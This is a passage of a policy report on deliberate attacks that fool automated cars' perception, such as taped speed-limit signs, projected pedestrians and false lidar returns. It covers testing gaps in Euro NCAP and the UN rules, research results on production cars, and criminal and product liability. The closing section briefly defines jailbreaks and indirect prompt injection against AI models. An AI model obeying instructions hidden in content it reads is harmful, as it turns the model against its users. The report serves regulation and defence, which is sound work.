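$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon.$$

One way to obtain a certificate is to use the network's scores. Let $m$ be the top label's score minus the runner-up's, and suppose an analysis of the network shows that this difference can't shrink by more than $K$ for each unit of change in the image. Then no change smaller than $m/K$ can alter the label. If $m$ is 2 and $K$ is 10, the certificate covers every change smaller than 0.2, including any designed by an attacker.

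A certificate applies to one image, but testers can combine it with sampling. If they photograph 300 randomly chosen signs and certify all 300 images, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of such views are vulnerable to changes within the budget. This is much stronger evidence than 300 failed attacks, because a certificate covers every change within the budget, including those an attack might not find. An attacker could still choose an unusual sign, viewed from an awkward angle, that the sample missed.

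The main weakness of a certificate is that it covers only changes within a set budget. Many certificates cover slight changes spread across the whole image, whereas tape makes a large change in a small area. Certificates for patches exist, but they hold only up to a stated patch size. A certificate also shows only that the label won't change, so it could cover a label that was wrong to begin with. It applies to the network alone, not to the camera's lens or to planning software that acts on a wrong speed limit from another source.

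ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, divides these methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, is background material on networks in general, as Alagarswamy and colleagues note. Its second part, from 2023, covers formal methods such as certificates. An authority could cite the series to specify how a laboratory should carry out an assessment, but would still have to decide which attacker to test cars against and what counts as a pass. PRISSMA's report also has a chapter on formal methods, with suggested requirements, a protocol and a discussion of the methods' limitations.

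### Who sets the threshold, and who updates it?

Régnier and colleagues note that none of the performance requirements in the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles (Regulation 2022/1426) refers to a possible AI component. They think approval requirements should be unambiguous and complete. They also think evaluators should divide the work among audits, simulation, track tests and open-road tests, and justify anything they leave out. In January 2025, the same month as BSI's guideline, France submitted a paper to GRVA on certifying transport systems that contain AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Discussion Topic*.

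On 27 May 2026, Germany and Japan proposed adding recommended requirements to the reference document of the UN's informal group on AI. UNECE's *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026) covers classifying the level of risk, deriving general and AI-specific requirements from it, setting requirements for datasets, and defining test criteria and thresholds. Evaluation would be iterative and continue throughout the vehicle's life. The proposal also includes a gap analysis to identify AI risks that existing standards don't cover, which could well include altered signs.

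The proposal draws partly on a guidance document that Germany gave the group in December 2025. Like BSI's guideline, it mostly concerns how to arrive at a threshold, and GlobalAutoRegs's summary lists no values. It would still improve on current practice, because a manufacturer that has to write down "less than 1%, against this attacker" before testing gives the authority something to challenge. But a manufacturer that also chooses the figure can pick one its car already meets.

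It is unclear how much of the proposal the final version will keep. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which went to WP.29 in June, presents its risk management practices as illustrative, so any threshold in the final version may be only an example.

Nobody has settled how to keep a requirement up to date either. It can become outdated when someone publishes a better attack or the manufacturer retrains the network. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), a presentation by an industry body for device security, suggests certifying a well-defined AI component in the exact configuration that the laboratory evaluated. The evaluation would cover the model's weights, the software around it and the mechanism for updating or retraining it. GlobalPlatform considers this more practical than a full evaluation under the Common Criteria, the general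 scheme for certifying IT security, because a full evaluation may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing.

An advantage of a narrow certificate is that it is clear when it no longer applies. If the network's weights change, the laboratory has to repeat at least some tests. Those should include every pattern that fooled an earlier version, since retraining can bring old errors back. The rule also needs a deadline for testing against new attacks, and it has to specify whether cars already on the road must pass. If it covers only new vehicle types, a car could keep its approval for years after a working attack on it became public.

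### Objections

A fixed list of attacks is not enough on its own, because manufacturers could train their networks on it. The laboratory can publish the kinds of pattern but keep the test patterns secret, replace them regularly, and include an adaptive search. It can also check for overfitting by comparing results on published and secret patterns. If a car misreads none of the published patterns but 15% of the secret ones, its network has been overfitted to the published list. The published patterns are still worth keeping as a minimum, because manufacturers should be able to defend against well-known attacks.

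Another objection is that published thresholds help attackers, who will cover 15% of a sign with tape if the rule only covers up to 10%. But an attacker can learn roughly the same thing by buying a car and experimenting, and the threshold doesn't reveal which patterns work. Publishing the laboratory's results for a particular car model would be far more dangerous, especially any pattern that succeeded. An authority can publish the threshold and the test method while keeping successful patterns confidential until the manufacturer has fixed the car. If the threshold were secret too, outsiders couldn't judge whether it was strict enough.

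The most serious objection is that robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. Training a network on adversarial examples often makes it somewhat worse at normal images. Suppose such training raises the error rate on ordinary signs from 0.5% to 1.5% and lowers it on altered signs from 50% to 5%. If $q$ is the share of signs that someone has altered, the total number of errors falls only when

$$0.45\,q > 0.01\,(1-q),$$

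which means that $q$ must exceed about 2.2%. On most roads the share of signs altered to fool cars is surely far smaller, so this network would make more mistakes overall.

Counting errors equally undervalues the robust network, since an attacker will choose the errors that do the most harm. Still, forcing every manufacturer to accept this trade-off could make roads less safe. This is the best reason to base the requirement on what the car does and leave the design to the manufacturer, who can keep the more accurate network and add a check on sudden speed increases. Such checks have a drawback, because drivers will have to confirm some genuine speed limit changes. An authority should therefore test ordinary signs alongside altered ones and set a minimum standard for both, so that a manufacturer can't pass one test by getting worse at the other.

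## Do approval and consumer rating tests include deliberate attacks?

No major approval or rating programme appears to prescribe a test with an altered sign, a projected pedestrian or false lidar returns. Testers use dummies and soft replica cars, vary the targets' positions and the lighting, and check whether the test car brakes. Euro NCAP now varies its tests much more than it used to, but its test-track rules exclude objects and surfaces that could mislead a sensor.

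Euro NCAP publishes detailed protocols, and the set-ups for its 2026 frontal-collision and speed-limit tests include no deliberate attacks. Technical services don't publish their cybersecurity test reports, so one of them may have tried an attack without the public knowing. There is no known record of such a test in the ratings from NHTSA, the US insurers' institute IIHS or the Chinese programme C-NCAP, but that doesn't rule one out.

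| Programme | Targets | What varies | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN No. 157 (lane keeping) | Real vehicles or soft copies, pedestrian dummies | Speed, position, road curvature; a drive in traffic | Not among the prescribed tests |
| UN No. 185 (automated driving) | Depends on the safety case | Depends on the safety case | No tests yet, because the regulation is not in force |
| UN No. 155 (cybersecurity) | The manufacturer's security measures | Depends on the risk assessment | None prescribed; results not published |
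| Euro NCAP, braking | Soft car, motorcyclist, cyclist, adult, child | Speed, position, angle, clutter, darkness, glare | Not tested |
| Euro NCAP, speed limits | Real road signs | Country, type of road, day and night | Not tested |
| NHTSA ratings | Soft car, pedestrian dummies | Speed, daylight and darkness | No record found |
| IIHS ratings | Soft car, pedestrian dummies | Speed, daylight and darkness | No record found |
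| C-NCAP | Soft car, pedestrian and two-wheeler dummies | Speed, position, daylight and darkness | No record found |

### Approval tests under the UN rules

Annex 5 of Regulation No. 157 lists the track tests for automated lane keeping. The car has to stay in its lane, follow another vehicle, cope with a vehicle that cuts in, and avoid a stationary car, a motorcycle or a pedestrian. The technical service chooses the speed, the type and position of the target, and the curvature of the road. It also drives the car in real traffic, on a route and at a time it chooses, and checks, among other things, whether the car obeys traffic rules.

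A technical service could use this freedom to run an unusual test. But the collision tests use objects that the car should avoid, so a car that also brakes for a picture of a pedestrian can pass them all.

Under No. 185, testers will run confirmatory tests to check the claims in the manufacturer's safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes guidance that pairs the regulation's text with explanations and examples and covers confirmatory testing. An altered sign could therefore be added as an example without changing the regulation. Without such an example, testers have nothing to confirm about altered signs if the safety case makes no claim about them.

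In cybersecurity approval, a technical service has little reason to test a lidar with a laser attack unless the manufacturer has documented a defence against such attacks.

The UN's tests for ordinary hazards are also still incomplete. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group on emergency braking met in Tokyo in November 2026 and agreed that night-time pedestrian tests were a priority. It expects the amended rules to enter into force in September 2028, with a transition lasting until 2030 or 2031.

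### Euro NCAP's braking tests

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) divides each scenario into a grid of speeds and positions. The manufacturer predicts how its car will perform in each cell, and the laboratory checks a random sample. If the manufacturer claims good results throughout, the car makes about 130 runs on the track.

The standard tests take place in dry weather with more than 1 km of visibility. In daylight tests, the light must exceed 2,000 lux and the car must not drive towards or away from direct sun. The view ahead must not contain highly reflective surfaces or silhouettes similar in shape to the target. These rules make results comparable between laboratories, but they also mean that a projected pedestrian would invalidate a standard run, because its silhouette resembles the target.

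Since January 2026 Euro NCAP has also used "robustness layers", which are small changes to a standard test. In the layers that concern decisions and control, the target moves a little faster, starts closer or approaches at a different angle, or a human driver replaces the steering robot. The laboratory picks one of these changes at random for each scenario and tries it on the track.

The perception layers cover rain, fog, dirt on the sensors, darkness, low sun, headlamp glare, clutter, and targets with an unusual colour or shape. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives exact layouts for some of them. A street-light pole 23 cm thick may stand 1 to 1.5 metres from the pedestrian's path, or the laboratory may add a bin, bollards, parked bicycles or a bystander. In one layout, a pole on a traffic island carries two road signs as clutter, and the car doesn't have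 to read them. For glare, a stationary car in the next lane shines its dipped headlights at the test car. This is the closest Euro NCAP comes to blinding a camera on purpose, although drivers routinely meet the same light at night.

*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* explains that these layers directly challenge the sensors and the software that interprets their data, but the laboratory doesn't routinely test them. Euro NCAP can request a track test for darkness, headlamp glare, clutter or obstruction, but otherwise relies on data that the manufacturer has collected on real roads. Manufacturers submit this data using the *Field Data Template* (2026). In the previous version, *Field Data Template* (2025), they tick the conditions they claim to handle, and deliberate deception is not among the options. Adding it would achieve little, because cars rarely if ever meet an attack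 on ordinary roads, so the data would contain almost none.

Robustness also accounts for only 4 of the 40 points for collisions with cars and motorcycles. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can still get a moderate to good overall rating. They also accept that Euro NCAP isn't fully independent where it relies on manufacturers' data, and call this reliance a transitional measure.

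The protocol could allow tests of attacks that create false objects. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h before a head-on collision, the manufacturer must submit a dossier showing that the system rarely reacts by mistake in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this with scenarios in which the car should not react. An empty track with false lidar returns would fit that description. However, the protocol doesn't specify the scenarios, and a manufacturer can prepare the dossier from ordinary driving alone.

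### Euro NCAP's speed-limit check

Euro NCAP began checking speed-limit displays on real roads in 2026. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes this as the first independent check of the displays' accuracy outside a test track. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), testers drive at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, with at least 10% of the distance after sunset. To earn the distance points, the car must show the correct limit for more than 80% of the distance. A second score measures how many limit changes it shows correctly, normally within two seconds.

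This test should expose outdated maps and cameras that often misread signs, but it can't show whether tape on a sign would cause a misreading. A car can show the wrong speed limit for almost 400 km of a 2,000 km route and still earn the points for distance. If the testers happened to pass an altered sign and the car showed the wrong limit for the next 2 km, its score would fall by 0.1 percentage points.

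The same protocol rewards the kind of function that McAfee fooled. A cruise control that adopts the detected speed limit can earn 8 points. When the set speed rises, the car has to start accelerating if traffic allows. Requiring the driver to confirm the new speed is one of the simplest defences against an altered sign, but the function can earn the same 8 points without it. The protocol also gives 2 points to cars that continuously download speed-limit data, which a manufacturer could use to check what the camera reads.

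### Clothing that hides a pedestrian

Tests with a standard dummy can miss large weaknesses even when nobody is attacking the car. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published research on pedestrians' clothing. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports tests of three 2023 cars: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* lists the dummy's four outfits: white clothing, black clothing, black clothing with reflective strips, and black trousers with a highly reflective jacket.

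The cars approached at 25 mph while the dummy crossed in front of them, with the crossing either unlit or lit at 10 or 20 lux. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it only once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, calling it "untenable" that safety clothing may make people harder for cars to recognise. The clothing is sold in ordinary shops and was not designed to fool cars, but it has the same effect as a hiding attack, in which a surface pattern makes the software miss an object that people see easily.

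Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is. Tests by the American motoring organisation AAA also found large differences between cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that high-visibility clothing sometimes improved a car's response to a pedestrian at night and sometimes stopped the car from detecting the pedestrian at all.

Euro NCAP tried similar changes while developing the robustness layers. Palao and colleagues describe research runs with four cars in which testers dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or dark clothes, put cones along the road in a misleading layout, or partly hid the dummy behind a cyclist. A few cones made some cars brake much less. Palao told Auto Express that some manufacturers had tuned their systems to Euro NCAP's tests rather than to real roads.

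Not all of these changes reached the 2026 protocol. Clothing now comes under the "appearance" layer, where the manufacturer submits its own data and the laboratory runs no track test. A car could therefore fail to detect someone in a reflective jacket, and no Euro NCAP track test would reveal it.

### Attacks that researchers have measured on commercial cars

The best evidence on how production cars respond to altered signs comes from academic research. Wang and colleagues took three published methods for hiding a sign from a camera and used each to compute patterns on two publicly available neural networks. They tried the patterns on STOP signs and 25 mph signs with four cars. One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. This gave them five recognition functions to attack and 30 combinations of method, network and function.

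The researchers drove at 5 mph across the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and repeated each combination three times. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Only two combinations hid a sign, and both involved a STOP sign and the same car, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same methods had an average success rate of 51.6% against networks other than those used to compute the attacks. The method with the best published result, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

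These failed attacks don't show that the other cars are robust. By the calculation used for clean test runs, an attack that fails three times out of three could still succeed up to 63% of the time. The researchers also didn't compute patterns for these particular cars, as a determined attacker with a car of the same model might.

They also found a design feature that makes signs harder to hide. Three of the four cars remembered a sign and its position after seeing it for one second, even when the researchers removed it and waited a minute before driving on. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. In a simplified version of their reasoning, let $a$ be the chance that the attack works at any one moment and $n$ the number of independent moments. Then

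$$P(\text{hidden}) = a^n, \qquad P(\text{false sign}) = 1-(1-a)^n.$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 10, the attack hides a real sign about 0.1% of the time but creates a false one about 99.9% of the time.

The low success rate is therefore poor evidence about false signs, which Wang and colleagues did not try on the four cars. Tape that turns 35 into 85 is an intermediate case. One misreading may be enough for the attack to work, depending on whether the car keeps its first or latest reading.

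Altered traffic signs have fooled real cars, as McAfee showed with tape. The attack in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* used printed speed-limit signs, computed without access to the car's software, with changes meant to be hard for people to notice. But it fooled a single commercial system, and none of these studies shows how a 2026 model would respond.

Even when researchers measure a failure, the result may not help buyers. Wang and colleagues name five models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, and tested four of them. Under an agreement with the companies, they don't reveal which four they tested or which car missed the STOP sign.

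### Euro NCAP's plans for 2029

Euro NCAP plans its next major update for 2029. Palao and colleagues expect it to give robustness more weight and extend the layers to low-speed collisions. They also want to assess cars across whole ranges of speeds, positions and angles, use more simulation, and rely less on manufacturers' data. They don't mention deliberate attacks.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Euro NCAP board decision due by early 2027 concerns EvaRID, a crash-test dummy for rear impacts that Euro NCAP might introduce from 2029. The decision is unrelated to perception systems.

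### Should these programmes test attacks?

Attacks are rare, which is a good reason to give them low priority. Palao and colleagues chose test variations partly for their relevance to real crashes, using European crash data, and no crash database is likely to contain many perception attacks. Ordinary failures are still common. AAA's test cars avoided the pedestrian in only 60% of night-time tests in 2025, up from zero in 2019. An extra night-time test with a pedestrian dummy will probably save more lives than one with a projected image.

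But crash data can't determine whether tests should include attacks at all. Investigators would often fail to recognise an attack, and a programme that waits for attacks to appear in crash statistics will start testing only after people have been hurt.

The need for repeatable tests is a stronger reason to exclude some attacks than others. Any laboratory can print the same altered sign, which makes it easier to reproduce than fog. A projected image depends on the road surface and the surrounding light, but testers already measure light. False lidar returns are the hardest to reproduce. Testers must aim the equipment at a moving car, and different lidars need different pulse timing, so the same equipment might be a severe test for one car and a trivial one for another.

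The amount of extra work depends on whether testers use known patterns or search for new ones. Ten runs with known patterns would add about 8% to the 130 or so runs that Euro NCAP already makes for frontal collisions. Searching for new patterns would take far longer. Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, and spending 20 working days on a search for each would occupy about ten teams all year. Such searches suit manufacturers and approval authorities better than a rating programme.

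Publishing a poor score also carries a risk, even if the programme withholds the successful attack pattern until the manufacturer has fixed the car. Withholding the car model too, as Wang and colleagues agreed to do, protects the manufacturer, but owners then don't know to avoid the function or ask for a fix.

These reasons justify leaving out expensive searches and, for now, laser attacks, but they are much weaker grounds for leaving out a few cheap tests. A laboratory could put the dummy in a reflective jacket and place a speed-limit sign altered with tape beside the track. The first test would catch a failure that already endangers road workers, and the second would show whether a cruise control that earns 8 points accelerates when it shouldn't.

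## Is the person who tampers responsible, or the manufacturer?

Both can be responsible. In many countries, someone who alters a road sign to fool cars commits a crime, and a manufacturer whose car was unreasonably easy to fool may owe damages for a resulting crash. But criminal law mainly deters people who expect to be caught, and liability claims usually follow an injury. Neither directly requires a manufacturer to test a car against perception attacks before selling it.

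### The case for treating it as ordinary crime

People could cause crashes by removing stop signs or dropping stones from bridges long before cars had cameras. The usual response is to punish the culprit, and nobody expects manufacturers to build cars that withstand falling stones. One view is that using tape to fool a camera is the same kind of crime, so the existing law is enough.

Many US states have laws that could apply to the person who tampers. California's Vehicle Code bans defacing an official sign or attaching anything to it without authority, so it covers a strip of tape even if no human driver would be misled. It also bans imitation traffic signs in view of a highway, which would probably cover a projected stop sign but not a projected pedestrian. If someone dies, prosecutors can bring more serious charges. In 1997 a Florida jury convicted three young people of manslaughter after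 three teenagers died at a junction where the stop sign was down, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 2001.

Section 315b of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) punishes people who endanger life, limb or valuable property by damaging road installations, creating obstacles or interfering with traffic in a similarly dangerous way. German courts have applied it to people who threw stones from motorway bridges. The basic offence carries up to five years in prison. It requires an actual danger, so if no susceptible car passes an altered sign, prosecutors could charge only an attempt.

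In England and Wales, a person commits an offence under section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* if they intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, put something on or over a road, interfere with a vehicle, or interfere "directly or indirectly" with traffic equipment such as signs. The danger must be obvious to a reasonable person, but there doesn't have to be a near miss. The *Road Traffic Act 1991* set the maximum sentence at seven years.

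The "obvious" test could be hard to meet for tape that human drivers would ignore, since a reasonable person might think it harmless. But the court must also consider what the accused knew. Someone who copied the pattern from a research paper on fooling cars therefore can't rely on other people not knowing the danger, though someone who put up a sticker as a joke might have a defence.

### What Britain changed for automated vehicles

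The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Great Britain, concluded in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) that most conceivable forms of interference were already criminal. In their view, section 22A covers defacing signs and using a laser to confuse a lidar, if the danger is obvious. They also noted that the Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 applies only when a beam dazzles or distracts a person in control of the vehicle, or is likely to, so it doesn't protect a car that has no such person.

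The commissions recommended two changes that bear on perception attacks. The first was to extend the offence of tampering with a vehicle's brakes or "mechanism", in section 25 of the 1988 Act, to sensors and software. Section 55 of the 2024 Act, *Amendment of tampering offence*, largely does this. "Mechanism" now includes equipment designed to allow or help something other than a person in the vehicle to control its motion, and any software in that equipment. The wording doesn't mention sensors, but a lidar used for automated driving should qualify. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.

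The second was a more serious offence for interference that leads an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. Prosecutors could already charge manslaughter, but the commissions thought its boundaries too uncertain. Section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds the offence to the 1988 Act as section 22B, with a maximum of 14 years in prison, but it is not yet in force. It applies only if a section 22A offence makes an authorised automated vehicle commit a "traffic infraction" (roughly, something that would be an offence if a human driver did it) and the infraction causes the death or injury.

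The three cases fit these offences unevenly:

| Attack | Section 22A: causing danger | Section 22B: death or serious injury | Section 25: tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered speed-limit sign | Yes, as interference with traffic equipment | Yes, if the car speeds and the speeding causes the harm | No, because the sign isn't part of the vehicle |
| Projected pedestrian | Probably, as interference with a vehicle | Doubtful, because a careful driver might also brake | Doubtful, because the camera works normally |
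| False lidar returns | Yes, as interference with a vehicle | Yes, if braking for nothing would count as careless driving | Arguable, because nobody touches the lidar |

Section 22B doesn't cover a car with only driver assistance. If the same tape made two cars speed and each killed someone, the person who placed it could face a different maximum sentence for each death if only one of the cars was driving itself. One respondent to the commissions' consultation objected to treating self-driving vehicles differently, and the commissions urged the government to consider extending the offence to conventional vehicles.

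Scotland has neither section 22A nor section 22B. Prosecutors there can use the common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct, which the commissions considered flexible enough.

### Is deceiving a sensor computer crime?

Hacking laws mostly assume that someone breaks into a computer or disables it. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, also covers deception. The Act makes it an offence to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization. Courts interpret "protected computer" so broadly that a modern car almost certainly qualifies.

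In the main driving example, an engineer finds a way to deface a stop sign so that her company's cars accelerate instead of stopping. The company's founder takes his fleet off the road, then defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign, and someone is hurt.

A prosecutor could argue that the founder violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by transmitting information from the sign to the car. If he had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the Act would almost certainly apply. Courts tend to interpret it broadly when public safety is at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court applied it to a man who had jammed a police dispatch system with a radio signal.

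The defence could reply that the founder bypassed no security measure, and that changing what a camera sees is not "transmission" in the ordinary sense. The car's detector is meant to receive images of signs, so he arguably caused no damage to it "without authorization". In *United States v. Kane*, a man exploited a flaw in a video poker machine by pressing its buttons in a particular order. The court didn't hold him liable under the Act, because he had bypassed no security.

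Calo and colleagues consider the two sides about equally strong. They also worry that a broad interpretation of hacking, one that covers defacing a sign to fool a car, might also cover wearing make-up to fool a facial-recognition camera. Many people would regard wearing the make-up as a reasonable way to protect their privacy.

As with the cybersecurity rules, the argument is stronger for false lidar returns than for tape, because the attacker sends a signal into the device, much as Mitra did.

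Later developments have not settled the question. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the part of the Act about exceeding authorized access, but the transmission offence doesn't depend on access. SC Media's report on a later conference talk by Kendra Albert, Bruce Schneier and others listed tape on a stop sign among several kinds of attack that might break hacking laws, some far more likely to do so than others. There appears to be no reported prosecution under the Act for deceiving a car's sensors.

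People who alter road signs can be punished under state traffic laws, whether or not the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers attacks on a vehicle's perception system. The Act's coverage matters more to researchers, who have produced nearly all the public evidence about these attacks, because it has no exemption for research. In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

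### When is the manufacturer liable in the United States?

An injured person can sue a manufacturer under state product liability law even if the car complied with federal safety standards. In many states, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the car was not reasonably safe without it.

Foreseeability is the easier part of a claim against the manufacturer over an altered speed-limit sign, because McAfee published its result in 2020 and NHTSA's guidance has mentioned road sign modification since 2022. A reasonable alternative design isn't hard to find either, since the manufacturer could have compared the sign with a map, rejected sudden large increases or asked the driver to confirm the new speed.

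The manufacturer will also argue that the crime, not the car's design, caused the crash. Courts often treat an unforeseeable criminal act as breaking the chain of causation. But many also accept that a crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that crime was likely. A landlord who doesn't fix a broken lock on a block of flats can't always blame the burglar, and a manufacturer that ignores a well-known way to deceive its cars' perception systems is in a similar position.

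*Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) shows the limits of this principle. A woman died after taking Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. Tampering was foreseeable, because similar poisonings had killed seven people in 1982. The court still ruled for the manufacturer, which had added several tamper-resistant features to the packaging. A manufacturer therefore has to take reasonable precautions, but they don't have to stop every criminal.

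One common way to judge a precaution is to compare its cost $B$ with the harm it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm $P$ multiplied by its size $L$. Omitting the precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L.$$

Suppose a check on sudden speed increases costs $2 million to develop and almost nothing to install, and would prevent an average of $4 in crash losses over each car's lifetime. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, it would prevent $4,000 in losses and wouldn't be worth the cost. For a million cars, it would prevent $4 million, twice what it costs. A large manufacturer therefore has much less excuse for leaving the flaw in place, even though the risk to each car is the same.

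A claim against the manufacturer is weaker if the car had only driver assistance, and it normally requires an injury. In *Cahen v. Toyota* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims by owners who said their cars were vulnerable to hacking, because nobody had hacked the cars and the risk was speculative. An owner who learns that tape can fool their car would probably face the same obstacle. NHTSA, however, can order a recall before anyone is injured.

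### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Cars sold before then remain under the 1985 directive.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the relevant safety requirements, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". For cars, those requirements come mainly from UN Regulation No. 155. A manufacturer can cite its approval under that regulation as evidence that its car was safe enough, but approval isn't a complete defence. The claimant can reply that nobody checked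 the car against altered signs.

Under Article 10, a court presumes that a car is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Vehicle law doesn't clearly require resistance to perception attacks, so someone injured by a car whose perception system was deceived will usually need another way to establish a defect. The court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Accelerating to 85 mph in a 35 mph zone looks like an obvious malfunction, but the manufacturer could reply that the car worked as designed.

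Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when both a defect and a third party's act caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, but the example makes it harder to argue that an attack is a special case. The manufacturer can still try to recover the money from the attacker.

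A victim can recover much less from the manufacturer in some US states than under the EU directive. Suppose a court awards $2 million and finds the attacker 75% responsible and the manufacturer 25%. Under the directive, the manufacturer would owe the full amount. In a US state where each defendant pays only its own share, the manufacturer would owe $500,000, and the victim would have to find the attacker to collect the rest.

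The directive retains a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it. That defence looks weak for altered signs, because researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to an image can fool a neural network, even if they haven't found every pattern that works. The manufacturer also can't escape liability merely by showing that the car was safe when it was sold, if the defect comes from failing to supply a software update needed to keep it safe. A manufacturer that reads about a working attack on its cars and does nothing therefore runs a considerable risk of liability.

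### One altered sign, two responsible parties

Suppose someone puts a small sticker on a speed-limit sign. Nearly every driver still reads the correct limit, but one model of automated car reads a much higher one, speeds up and hits a cyclist.

In England, the person who applied the sticker has interfered with traffic equipment. If prosecutors can show the person knew the sticker fooled cars, section 22A should apply, and section 22B would cover the injury once it is in force. Under the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's reading of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer would compensate the cyclist first. The insurer could then claim the money back from anyone else liable, whether the attacker or the manufacturer. The cyclist wouldn't have to sue a car company over a neural network, which the commissions thought few individuals could afford.

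The regulatory part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, also not yet in force, would treat the same event as a problem for the company. A designated company must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The government may suspend a vehicle's authorisation after a traffic infraction, and the Act makes no exception for infractions that an outsider caused. Inspectors could investigate why the car misread the sign without having to decide who was to blame. The attacker could therefore go to prison, and the company could independently lose permission to run its cars.

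The insurance scheme is harder to apply to false lidar returns, because the insurer pays only if the automated vehicle "caused" the accident. The commissions give the example of an automated vehicle that stops unexpectedly, after which the car behind it is hit by a third car. They found it uncertain how far the automated vehicle would have caused that collision, and left the question to the courts.

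### The limits of each view

Deterrence depends on catching attackers, and attacks on perception systems can leave little evidence. Even a convicted attacker may be unable to compensate a seriously injured victim.

The comparison with stones also has a weakness. A manufacturer can do little about stones, which damage any car they hit, but the sticker affects only cars with a particular flaw, and only the manufacturer can remove that flaw from all of them. One software update could make every such sticker harmless, while police might have to find each one.

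Manufacturer liability also has limits, because no design resists every attack. A careful human driver would also obey a perfect copy of a sign showing a plausible higher speed limit, and would often be fooled by a projected pedestrian. Holding the manufacturer liable in those cases would make it an insurer against crime.

A useful test is therefore whether a careful driver would also have been fooled. If so, the attacker should normally be solely responsible, unless the manufacturer ignored a cheap safeguard, such as a radar check, that its car could easily have used. If only the car was fooled, and a reasonable precaution would have prevented the crash, the manufacturer should share responsibility.

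Calo and colleagues take a similar position, warning against stretching hacking law to cover deception but also calling it irresponsible for companies to ignore the risk. They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat poor resistance to known attacks as an unfair business practice, without first deciding whether tricking a machine is hacking. Limiting the duty to known attacks would give manufacturers something definite to test for and let the agency act before anyone was hurt.

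## What does the vehicle experience suggest for rules on general-purpose AI?

The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to test whether people can deliberately fool the models. It doesn't clearly require the same kind of testing from car manufacturers. But AI developers still largely decide how well their models must resist such attempts, so several weaknesses of the vehicle rules could reappear in the rules on AI models.

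Two kinds of attack matter most here. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something its provider trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the model later reads. Indirect prompt injection is the closer parallel to tape on a road sign, because in both cases the attacker changes something in the system's surroundings and waits for the system to read it.

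*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications and IT standards body ETSI, defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs". That definition covers both a road sign altered with tape and a jailbreak. But neither this standard nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models discusses vehicles, so the lessons below are inferences from comparing these documents with vehicle rules.

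### What the rules require on jailbreaks and other attacks

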